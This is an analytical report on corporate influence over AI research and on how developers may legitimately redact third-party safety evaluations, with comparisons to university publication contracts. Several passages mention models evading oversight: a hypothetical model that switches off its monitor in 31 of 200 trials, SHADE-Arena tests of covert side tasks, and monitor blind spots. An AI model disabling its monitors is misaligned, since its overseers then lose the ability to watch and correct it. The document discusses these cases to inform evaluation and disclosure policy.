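Professors who worked on ethics were no more likely to have company grants than other AI professors. This is evidence against companies singling out ethicists, though a grant to an ethicist may matter more than a grant to another AI professor.

Abdalla and Abdalla found that 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors with known financial histories at four elite universities (97 per cent) had some financial tie to technology companies. They defined ties very broadly, including PhD fellowships, consulting and internships at any point in a career. They say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence academia, and that the four universities may not be typical.

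Studies that count papers get lower figures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 per cent. The company share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are lower bounds because some authors don't acknowledge their funders. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

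Other researchers have counted papers with at least one author employed by a company. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65 per cent of papers about language processing had such an author, as did more than a third of those from 2024. But *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share at five AI conferences had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021.

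All these figures predate some very large funding offers, such as the $200 million Anthropic committed in July 2026 to outside research on how society should prepare for AI's economic effects (*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026).

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The best evidence on disclosure comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for ties between their 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It counted a tie if an author had worked for one of these companies, taken its money or published with its employees within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

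A reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in 20 per cent of cases, while the researchers found one in 49 per cent (95 per cent credible region 43 to 55). Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

Some of these authors may have thought they had nothing to declare, since the most common tie was an earlier collaboration, and a grant from Google counted as a tie even if the paper was about Facebook. But authors failed to disclose funding about as often as collaboration, and that omission is harder to excuse.

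Editors had undisclosed ties too. Of the 80 academic editors the researchers identified, 34 per cent had a tie. Papers by their own recent co-authors made up 11 per cent of the papers these editors handled. The researchers found no case of an editor without ties handling a recent co-author's paper.

When the researchers include reviewers, they estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. They conclude that at most one paper in five was independent of industry influence. That goes too far, because a tie is not the same as influence, and the estimate for reviewers is based on just 82 people who had agreed to be named. The real number of ties is probably higher, though, because the public records included only 14 per cent of the years of company funding that the researchers found on editors' CVs.

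The researchers did not release their data, because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't easily check the count. They also disclosed that Meta had named one of them on a $50,000 grant in 2018, although he received none of the money, and that Microsoft has supported a research centre that two of them belong to.

Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) quotes Bak-Coleman's proposal that journals audit their published social media papers and correct the record where authors broke the rules. Stricter disclosure is practical, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows. It includes a checklist that asks authors about free computing, access to models, shares and relatives who work for AI companies, and it even reports who paid for about $70 of model use.

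### Topics and conclusions

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers by subject. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern would suit the companies, since the first subject draws attention to users and the second to the product. But the team could not tell whether funding had changed researchers' interests or companies had picked researchers who already studied users. The team also compared only the papers' topics, not their findings.

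*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by the same four researchers, gives an example that bears more directly on research conclusions. In one experiment from Meta's 2020 election partnership, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. The p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as statistically significant. After the team corrected for testing many outcomes, the figure was 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. But Meta's own researchers had used a threshold of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, and the effect on voting would have been significant by that standard.

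The correction was good practice, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But if companies judge benefits leniently while academics judge harms strictly, the literature as a whole will make the product look better than it is, even if each paper is defensible.

### Google's review of its employees' papers

Most allegations of direct pressure concern companies' own employees. An employer can normally decide whether to publish work it has paid for, so these cases are a poor guide to how companies treat outside researchers. They still affect the scientific record, because employees publish at the same conferences as academics and often write papers with them.

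In 2020, Google began requiring its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", which included bias in Google's services. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) found at least three cases in which the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they needn't hide the real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and lead to political polarisation. The published version said the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

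This is unusually direct evidence, because Reuters saw the draft and could compare it with the final text. In another case, researchers found that AI models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter book. After company reviews, the researchers removed a passage on the legal risks, but Google let them publish the finding.

The best-known dispute led to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, in December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google told her to retract it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' accounts:

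- Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Google then gave her about a week to retract it. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them.
- Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although reviews required two weeks. He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

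Dean and Gebru also disagree about how she left Google. Dean said that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she returned.

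Dean raised ordinary objections to the paper, but a conference's reviewers could have raised them and asked for revisions. On either account, Google decided for itself that the paper wasn't good enough. Its internal review also affected researchers it didn't employ, who had co-written the paper. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" process. Two months later, Google's research executives promised staff that they would change its reviews, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The paper came out that March.

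### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI has faced similar complaints from its own staff. In 2025, four anonymous people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Gizmodo reports that one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team was in effect working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. He now works at METR. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope.

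Two other former employees had complained earlier. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

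Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises a later New York Times report that also relied on anonymous sources. Those sources said that Chris Lehane, who had worked in lobbying before joining OpenAI, had stopped or sidelined research on AI's environmental effects, the gender gap in ChatGPT use and how ChatGPT influences people's career decisions.

Several people have made similar complaints over two years, which makes them more believable. But without drafts like the one Reuters saw at Google, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed sound findings or dropped weak projects. OpenAI has also published at least one awkward result, a study that found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee (Fortune, August 2026).

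Two of that study's five authors were academics whom OpenAI had paid, and the other three were its employees. OpenAI also has an "Economist in Residence" programme, which brings professors onto its research team part-time. Arrangements like these make it harder to tell employees' research from academic research, and a reader who sees a university's name may assume the authors were more independent than they were.

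### Joan Donovan and Harvard

Joan Donovan, an outside researcher, led a project on online misinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School. In late 2021, her team began studying a large collection of leaked Facebook documents. That December, Harvard received $500 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a foundation run by Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan.

Two years later, Donovan alleged in a complaint that Harvard had restricted her speech and then dismantled her team (Bajak, 2023, *Whistleblower allegation*). She sent the complaint to the Massachusetts attorney general and the US Department of Education (GBH News, 2023). She also alleges that Meta pressured the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf. Columbia Journalism Review notes that Elmendorf was a friend of Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, and went to her wedding in 2022, four days before he moved to close Donovan's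 project.

Harvard denies that the donation turned its leaders against Donovan, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* (2023). The university said that a faculty member must lead any research project at the school and that Donovan was staff rather than faculty. It said it had tried and failed to find a professor to take over.

Donovan said in her disclosure, published by Whistleblower Aid (2023), that she had raised ample funding, which Harvard still held. If so, lack of money doesn't explain the closure, but Harvard's rule about faculty leadership might. The donation and the friendship gave Harvard a motive to avoid offending Meta, much as Apotex's planned donation had given the University of Toronto a motive to avoid offending Apotex. But they don't establish that Harvard acted on that motive. A message in which someone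 at Harvard linked Donovan's work to the donation would be much stronger evidence.

If Donovan's account is right, a freedom-to-publish clause would not have helped her, because she had no contract with Meta and the alleged pressure came through her employer.

### The case for taking the money

Some research would be very hard to do without companies' help. Abdalla and Abdalla want researchers on technology's social effects to be financially independent, but acknowledge that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, reports worries about the rigour and neutrality of company research but also stresses the value of companies' data on how people use their products.

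Funding can matter as much as access. Anthropic's $200 million fund plans grants of mostly $5 million to $30 million for projects such as large randomised trials of income support. Academics could learn a lot from trials that size. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who worked on both studies with Bak-Coleman, asks what the "funding-starved social sciences" will lose by taking the money.

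Company funding may give companies control over which questions researchers study. Anthropic's five priorities concern how workers and governments can adapt to AI, and none concerns whether companies should introduce it more slowly. But the agenda goes beyond narrow self-interest, since it includes research on taxing AI companies' profits and computing. Anthropic says it wants grantees to share what they learn at key milestones, but it doesn't say in the agenda who makes the final decision on publication.

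Other programmes make firmer promises. Anthropic says the recipients of $5 million in grants for research on users' well-being will work "fully independently" and publish openly. OpenAI is offering $5 million for research on teenagers and AI. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that OpenAI scores proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favour AI companies. That criterion is sensible, but OpenAI still influences which proposals win.

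Researchers with company ties still publish criticism. A former Google intern co-wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project*, and Bak-Coleman's co-authors had accepted travel costs and speaking fees from technology companies. Company involvement doesn't necessarily make research sloppy. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that papers with company authors had recently begun to document their methods better than purely academic ones, perhaps because the company papers still being published are essentially academic work. But good documentation doesn't rule out bias, as medicine's funding effect shows, and nobody can count the critical papers that researchers never wrote because they couldn't get funding or data.

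### Is there evidence from AI safety research?

No study appears to have measured whether company funding changes the conclusions of AI safety research. The closest evidence is the edited draft at Google, which employees wrote, and the skew in topics, which was found in social media research. The FrontierMath case involved a hidden funder but no changed result.

Researchers could start by comparing company-funded and independent papers that ask the same question about the same model, with judges rating the conclusions without knowing who funded each paper. Suppose 60 per cent of independent papers and 76 per cent of funded ones reached a conclusion that suited the developer, which is roughly the gap in medicine. A study would need about 130 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

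A study comparing company-funded and independent papers might struggle to find 130 papers by people with no company ties at all, given that Abdalla and Abdalla found only one such professor among the 33 ethicists whose histories they knew. A narrower definition of ties, such as funding for the paper itself, would make the comparison easier. But the "independent" group would then include people who had taken company money before, which could hide part of the effect. The study's judges would also need a rule for what suits a developer, since calling a model dangerous might support its developer's case for regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

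Even a clear gap could arise because companies choose researchers who already agree with them. To test for influence, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so if the winners' later conclusions favored the company more often, the grant would be the likely cause. Researchers could apply this method to the proposals on teenagers that OpenAI scored if the company released the scores, but $5 million in awards of up to $1 million each may fund too few projects to detect an effect.

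The most direct way to test whether a developer's pre-publication review changed a piece of research is to compare the drafts from before and after the review. METR has said that developers' reviews did not change its conclusions, and readers could check this if METR published its earlier drafts.

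## Which reasons for developer review are legitimate?

Comparing drafts would show what a developer changed, but some changes are reasonable. A report on an unreleased model might contain a customer's name, a working attack or a training method that cost millions to develop. The table lists the main reasons a developer might give for changes, the harm publication could do, the smallest measure that would prevent that harm, and how long the measure needs to last.

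| Reason | Possible harm | Narrowest measure | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Exposes a customer or employee | Remove identifying details | Permanently |
| Unpatched vulnerability | Lets attackers exploit the flaw | Publish the finding and hold back the method | Until the developer fixes it, with a fixed deadline |
| Help with weapons | Teaches someone how to build one | Publish scores and withhold questions, answers and steps | As long as the details are dangerous |
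| Trade secret | Gives a rival costly knowledge | Replace the detail with a range or a general description | Until the secret is public or obsolete |
| Patent | Can cost the company its patent | Delay the description of the invention | Weeks, while the company files |
| Factual error | Misleads readers | Let the developer comment and the evaluator decide | A week or two before publication |
| Helping competitors | Speeds up rivals, who may be less careful | Publish measured effects and withhold methods | Until rivals have the methods |
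| Reputation | Costs the company customers or investors | Let the developer publish a reply | No delay |

Most of these reasons can justify removing details, but none seems to justify a veto over publication. An evaluator can usually take out the harmful details and publish the rest. Even if nearly every detail is dangerous, the evaluator can still say that it found a serious problem and reported it to the government.

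### Personal data, security flaws and dangerous knowledge

Protecting personal data is the easiest reason to accept. Embedded evaluators who study how people use a model may come across medical questions or private messages, and they can delete or paraphrase these without weakening the report. Small groups need more care, since a report that three of the four engineers on a named team ignored an alert makes those engineers easy to identify. Privacy starts to look like a pretext if the company still objects after the identifying details are removed. The researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled in 2021 suspected that the company was using privacy as a pretext.

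An unpatched security flaw justifies delaying part of a report. An evaluator who finds a command that disables a model's monitoring can publish the failure rate at once and hold back the command. Because models train on public text, a later model could also learn about a monitor's blind spot from the report that describes it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) ends with a canary string, a unique code that helps developers detect whether a model has trained on a document. If the delay lasts until the developer fixes the flaw, the developer can suppress the finding by not fixing it. The evaluator therefore needs a date after which it can publish regardless, though it may still choose to withhold an attack that nobody knows how to stop.

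Preventing the spread of weapons knowledge is the strongest reason for secrecy, because the harm could be enormous and nobody could undo the publication. Some tests use detailed questions and answers on how to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators keep such datasets private and instead explain how they built and validated them, perhaps with invented examples. The guidance treats jailbreaks similarly, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would give the public step-by-step instructions.

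Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote the guidance as part of an international network of government bodies. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it as "a case for maximum transparency". The guidance lists three kinds of material to withhold: dangerous datasets, methods of attack, and test questions that future models might train on. It doesn't list trade secrets or developers' reputations, and it lets the evaluator decide what to withhold. However, the institutes' own agreements with developers may well protect trade secrets too.

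The industry's approach is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides information from biological safety tests into what companies should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The Forum is concerned about dangerous details and also about "attention hazards", where a report could increase risk by making people aware of how they might misuse AI. A developer could abuse the second reason much more easily, because almost any alarming score might draw attention to misuse. But a score doesn't tell anyone how to cause harm, and SecureBio has published such scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

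### Trade secrets and patents

Information generally loses trade secret protection once it becomes public, so a company can't undo the damage. But evaluators can often make their point without revealing the secret. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism of Anthropic to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could still see that the changes were plausibly large enough to make the older model's behaviour weak evidence about the newer one's.

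This won't always work. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk. For example, rivals want to know how much computing a company uses in training, and outsiders could use that figure to estimate how capable its next model will be. A developer can also claim that results it dislikes are trade secrets. A failure rate, such as how often a model switches off its monitor, is a poor candidate for a trade secret because a rival learns almost nothing from it about how to build a model.

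Companies also worry that evaluators will leak what they see, but reviewing a draft doesn't prevent that. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

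METR's confidentiality policy deals with more ordinary leaks, such as careless conversation. According to METR, the policy sorts information into six levels, and new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because ruling things out also reveals information. METR also warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

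These rules limit what the public can learn. METR's staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability. Much of what METR knows can therefore reach the public only through reports that developers have the right to redact.

Patents matter less in AI evaluation than in drug research. In many countries, publishing an invention before filing for a patent can forfeit the right to one, so a company may fairly ask for time to file. But an evaluator's discovery that a model disables its monitor isn't the developer's invention. If the report also describes a new training method, the evaluator can leave out the method and publish the finding on time. A developer that repeatedly asks for more time to file new patent applications probably has another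 main reason for the delay.

### Accuracy and reputation

Developers often know things that would save an evaluator from a mistake. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR published that this made it slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

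An evaluator needs the developer's comments to correct errors like this, but not its approval. A deadline for comments would prevent anything like Boots's four-year attack on Dong's thyroid study. The developer could still publish its objections alongside the report.

Reputation is the only reason in the table that doesn't justify withholding anything. If a finding is wrong, the evaluator should correct it because it is wrong. If it is right, the company's reputation suffers because customers have learned something they would want to know. When a true finding would be misleading without context, the developer can supply that context in a reply. Developers have strong reasons to worry about reputation, especially while some are preparing to sell shares to the public, but they are unlikely to say so and will more often present the worry as a concern about accuracy or confidentiality.

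### METR's four criteria

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it judged the company's redactions on four criteria:

- Scope, which concerns the general nature and extent of what the company removed.
- Justification, or whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave publicly.
- Balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
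- Materiality, or whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic made five redactions and explained each in a footnote. It gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of them. METR thought this label was broadly appropriate, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth redaction, and METR thought Anthropic should also have mentioned operational security.

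METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

The criteria are useful because a redaction can pass one and fail another. For example, a company might remove a real trade secret but also cut the three paragraphs around it. The stated reason for a redaction matters too, since readers will probably defer more to a company that cites public safety than to one that cites its own commercial interests. But readers must trust METR to apply the criteria properly to passages they can't see. In March, Anthropic could also have vetoed the review in which METR judged its redactions, a power METR hoped developers would give up in future.

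### Information "that could accelerate other AI developers"

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, explained the redactions to a parliamentary committee, saying the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also speed up other developers.

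A developer can have both commercial and safety reasons for the same redaction. If Anthropic has found ways to speed up its research, rivals could use them to catch up, which would cost Anthropic money. Rivals could also build dangerous models sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards, which could harm everyone. But the public may need the same information to judge whether AI is starting to improve itself faster than people can manage.

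METR's criteria make these redactions harder to defend than the ones in March:

- The scope was much wider, covering most of the key evidence rather than five passages.
- The justification is plausible, but it doesn't tell readers how much Anthropic was protecting its business and how much it was trying to prevent a faster race.
- The balance is different because the evidence would have told the public a lot. White called the difficulty of checking METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and lawmakers would want good evidence about speed before setting one.
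- Materiality in March meant relevance to METR's disagreements with Anthropic. For METR's own assessment, the natural question is whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and they did.

Anthropic may still have been right to redact the details if they would help a careless rival build a dangerous model months earlier. It could redact less by publishing measurements but withholding methods, so that readers learn how much faster the work has become but not how. This would only partly solve the problem, because figures on computing or staffing can also reveal a company's strategy.

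### Should evaluators publish evidence or conclusions?

Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to report their conclusions while keeping some of the evidence private. A company that expected everything to become public would probably show evaluators less, so keeping some evidence private may lead to better-informed conclusions. People similarly rely on auditors' opinions of company accounts without seeing every invoice.

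Cotra argues, however, that AI evaluators lack the settled standards that financial auditors have. In September 2026, she wrote that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge difficult questions of interpretation for themselves.

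Cotra gives three benefits of transparent evidence. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety practices to try them, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators did rigorous work, making it harder for companies to rely on friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that evaluators lack the time to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code.

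Cotra's first benefit makes Anthropic's reason for the November redactions harder to judge. She wants other developers to learn from the published evidence, at least when it concerns how to align or monitor models. Helping a rival improve its monitoring would be good for everyone, while helping it automate research might not be. Anthropic's phrase could cover both kinds of information, and outsiders can't tell which kind it removed.

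The case for secrecy also depends on whether anyone else can restrain the developer's rivals. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to jointly regulate advanced AI. Researchers could see nearly all of one another's work, including training code, and the two countries could agree to ban anything that worried them. Sharing a dangerous method might then lead to a ban, whereas without such a deal it could give the method to a competitor that has accepted no limits.

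A compromise is to show the evidence to people who don't build AI models. The Canadian guidance suggests giving governments and independent oversight bodies sensitive details that the public doesn't get. After Anthropic refused to provide the full report, Byrne (2026), who chairs the parliamentary committee, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said it didn't rule out sharing the report in confidence. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, but it would need to explain why the committee couldn't keep the report secure.

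An evaluator could also tell the public how much the private evidence changed its estimate. Suppose it would put the chance that a company's progress had doubled at 50 per cent based on the public evidence alone, and at 80 per cent after seeing everything. The private evidence multiplied its odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1. A sceptical reader who started at 25 per cent, or odds of 1:3, could apply the same factor and reach 4:3, or about 57 per cent.

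That reader would still have to trust the evaluator's factor of 4. Given the same evidence, another expert might have chosen a factor of 2, which would leave the reader at 40 per cent. This is why Cotra wants readers to see the evidence themselves.

### What evaluators need to hide from developers

Evaluators need secrecy too, mainly to keep developers from training models on their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues found that current methods of outside evaluation are especially poor at protecting evaluators' privacy. Pre-publication review could make this worse, because a draft with full transcripts reveals the questions to the developer. An evaluator may therefore need to redact its draft before sending it for review.

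ISED recommends that evaluators keep some questions private to check results on the published ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 published questions correctly but only 60 of 100 equally difficult private ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the model has probably trained on the published questions or close copies of them. Withholding a handful of questions doesn't prevent this, because developers can use the published ones to generate more training material. According to the guidance, only withholding a large proportion would substantially reduce the risk, though evaluators disagree about how much.

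Secret test questions create the same problem as a developer's redactions, because readers can't check whether the test was any good. The evaluator may have little reason to hide a model's bad result but could have reason to hide a badly designed test. Another evaluator could inspect the questions in confidence, and the published report could explain how the first evaluator wrote and checked them.

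### A test for proposed changes

A change is protective if it prevents a specific harm and removes no more than it has to. It is suppressive if its main effect is to make the result look better. An evaluator can ask five questions about each change a developer requests:

1. What harm would this passage cause, and to whom?
2. Would the developer want the same change if the model had done well?
3. Would a smaller change prevent the harm?
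4. When will the information stop being harmful?
5. Will readers still know what the evaluator concluded and how much depends on the missing evidence?

Suppose the evaluator's draft says that the model switched off its monitor in 31 of 200 trials and failed the test. The draft also includes transcripts and some background on training, and the developer requests five changes.

| Requested change | Developer's reason | Evaluator's answer |
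|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer's email address | Privacy | Accept permanently, because readers lose nothing. |
| Remove the command that switched off the monitor | Attackers could use it | Accept until a fixed date, and publish the 31 failures now. |
| Remove the amount of computing that went into training | Trade secret | Accept, but say that it was several times more than for the previous model. |
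| Remove the figure of 31 | Confidential test result | Refuse, unless the developer can identify a specific harm. |
| Replace "fails" with "has room for improvement" | Accuracy | Refuse, and let the developer publish its objection. |

If the failure count of 31 were really confidential, the developer would also withhold a count of zero. The evaluator can check whether the developer has published similar figures for earlier models. This test doesn't work for every kind of secret. A developer can have a good reason to withhold only the attacks that succeed, since those are dangerous to publish and failed ones may be harmless.

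A request to withhold details would be harder to judge if the transcripts showed that the model learned to disable its monitor through a new training method that also made it much better at research. The developer would want to keep the method secret whatever the test had found, and publishing it might help rivals build models with the same fault. But without knowing the method, outsiders couldn't judge whether the fault was likely to return in the next model. The evaluator could publish the failure rate, say that the explanation for it depends on a method it can't describe, and show that method in confidence to a government institute. The developer wouldn't need to remove the failure rate or the statement that something was missing to protect the method.

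## How do university contracts protect the right to publish?

For decades, universities have dealt with sponsors who want to change or delay research, and many now use a standard freedom-to-publish clause. The sponsor sees the draft and has a fixed period to comment or ask the researchers to remove its confidential data. It may delay publication briefly to file a patent, but it cannot forbid publication. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, most American and Canadian research universities have similar written policies, which usually limit delays to less than six months.

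### The UK's model clause

The UK government's *Lambert toolkit* includes seven model contracts for research between one university and one company. Under the first, the UK government's *Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), the university owns the results and publication works as follows:

1. The university tells the company what its staff or students intend to publish at least 30, 60 or 90 days before they submit it. The two sides choose the figure when they sign.
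2. The company has 15 or 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the publication "may proceed".
3. If the company reasonably believes it needs time to seek a patent, it can delay publication for up to a number of months fixed in the contract.
4. The company can block publication of confidential information that it brought to the project, but not of the results.

The second step is the opposite of OpenAI's 2025 clause, under which an evaluator who hears nothing cannot publish. The right to publish also survives if the contract ends early. An optional term lets the company end the project on three months' notice, but it must then keep paying the staff it was funding until their contracts end or the project's planned end date, whichever comes first. A company that ended a project to avoid a bad result would save little money, and the researchers could still publish what they had.

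These protections depend on who owns the results. Under the UK government's *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018), the company can own results that relate directly to the "characteristics" or "use" of materials it supplied. Those results count as its confidential information, and it can block their publication if it cannot patent them or chooses not to. If the invented evaluator, who tested a model that switched off its monitor in 31 of 200 trials, had signed Agreement 1, the model would be the company's secret but the evaluator could publish the figure of 31. Under Agreement 4A, the company could own the figure, because it describes how the model behaves, and could then block its publication, because a failure rate cannot be patented. OpenAI's 2025 terms, which make the evaluator's own work product confidential, are closer to 4A.

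Agreement 5, for contract research, allows no academic publication. The UK government's *University and business collaboration agreements* explains that the company pays full market rates for this research, and that companies generally get more rights the more they contribute. The model agreements are optional, so a university that wants the money can give up its right to publish.

### Limits at US universities

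US universities set similar limits in their own policies. Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) lets sponsors comment but not "make or demand unilateral changes", and the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* rules out any "veto or censorship authority". Under Arizona State University's *RSP 406* (2004), the sponsor identifies its confidential information and the university removes it. The table shows how long sponsors can delay a paper.

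| Policy | Ordinary review | Longest delay, including for patents |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | 30 days | 60 days |
| Arizona State University | 30 days | 90 days |
| University of Oregon | 60 days | 90 days |

Harvard's provost can approve longer delays, and the university keeps a record of these exceptions. A public university's rule in the Ohio Administrative Code bans "sponsor editorial control" but allows up to 120 days for comments, which is still much shorter than the years Dong waited.

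Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) sets a limit of 90 days and is unusually strict about redactions. A company that wants to protect confidential information can't just object that a report is too sensitive. It must identify each sentence that would disclose the information, and promise not to obstruct publication for any other reason. Stanford also refuses contracts that stop it from disclosing the contract's existence, the sponsor's identity or the results. OpenAI's 2025 terms would break this rule because they make the agreement itself confidential.

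Both universities allow longer delays before publication when many hospitals run a trial together, so that the group can publish its combined results first. Harvard generally accepts up to 18 months, but its researchers may publish sooner to warn people about "an urgent and significant health or safety issue", an exception that could have helped Olivieri.

Companies usually accept these rules. UIDP, which drafts guidance on research contracts for universities and companies, reports the industry view that delaying publication to file a patent application generally solves the timing problem. Companies still expect to control their confidential information and to be able to have it deleted.

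### The fundamental research exemption

US universities also have a legal reason to insist on open publication. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology and software to foreigners, including foreign students in the US, so a university might need a licence before some of its students could join a project. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these rules, exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

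BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* still allows a sponsor to review a draft for two purposes. The sponsor may check that publication would not compromise patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay, or that the researchers have not inadvertently revealed proprietary information it gave them. The standard university clause stays close to these limits, but a veto goes well beyond them. The University of California warns that research no longer qualifies as fundamental research if the sponsor will use its review to consider withholding the results. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a private side deal between the lead researcher and the sponsor also disqualifies the research, even if the main contract doesn't mention the deal.

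The exemption lets university negotiators refuse a veto without accusing the sponsor of planning to suppress anything, because they can say that signing would create legal trouble for the university. It also gives administrators who may not care much about one professor's paper a reason to defend it. Harvard mentions another incentive, that restricting access to research results can affect whether a university owes tax on the income.

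An independent AI evaluator could also qualify for the exemption, because the BIS rule is not limited to universities. But the exemption would probably give the evaluator little bargaining power. A report of how often a model fails a test rarely contains technology that export controls cover, so the evaluator would lose little by accepting a veto over publication. The exemption also covers only research results. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* notes that the exemption does not automatically extend to proprietary software or information that researchers receive, so any controls on an unreleased model would still apply.

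### Did medical schools refuse vetoes?

In 2004, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked 122 US medical schools which terms they would accept in clinical trial contracts, and 107 took part. About 85 per cent said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish the results, according to *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016). That left about 16 schools that would, so a company that wanted a veto could take its trial to one of them.

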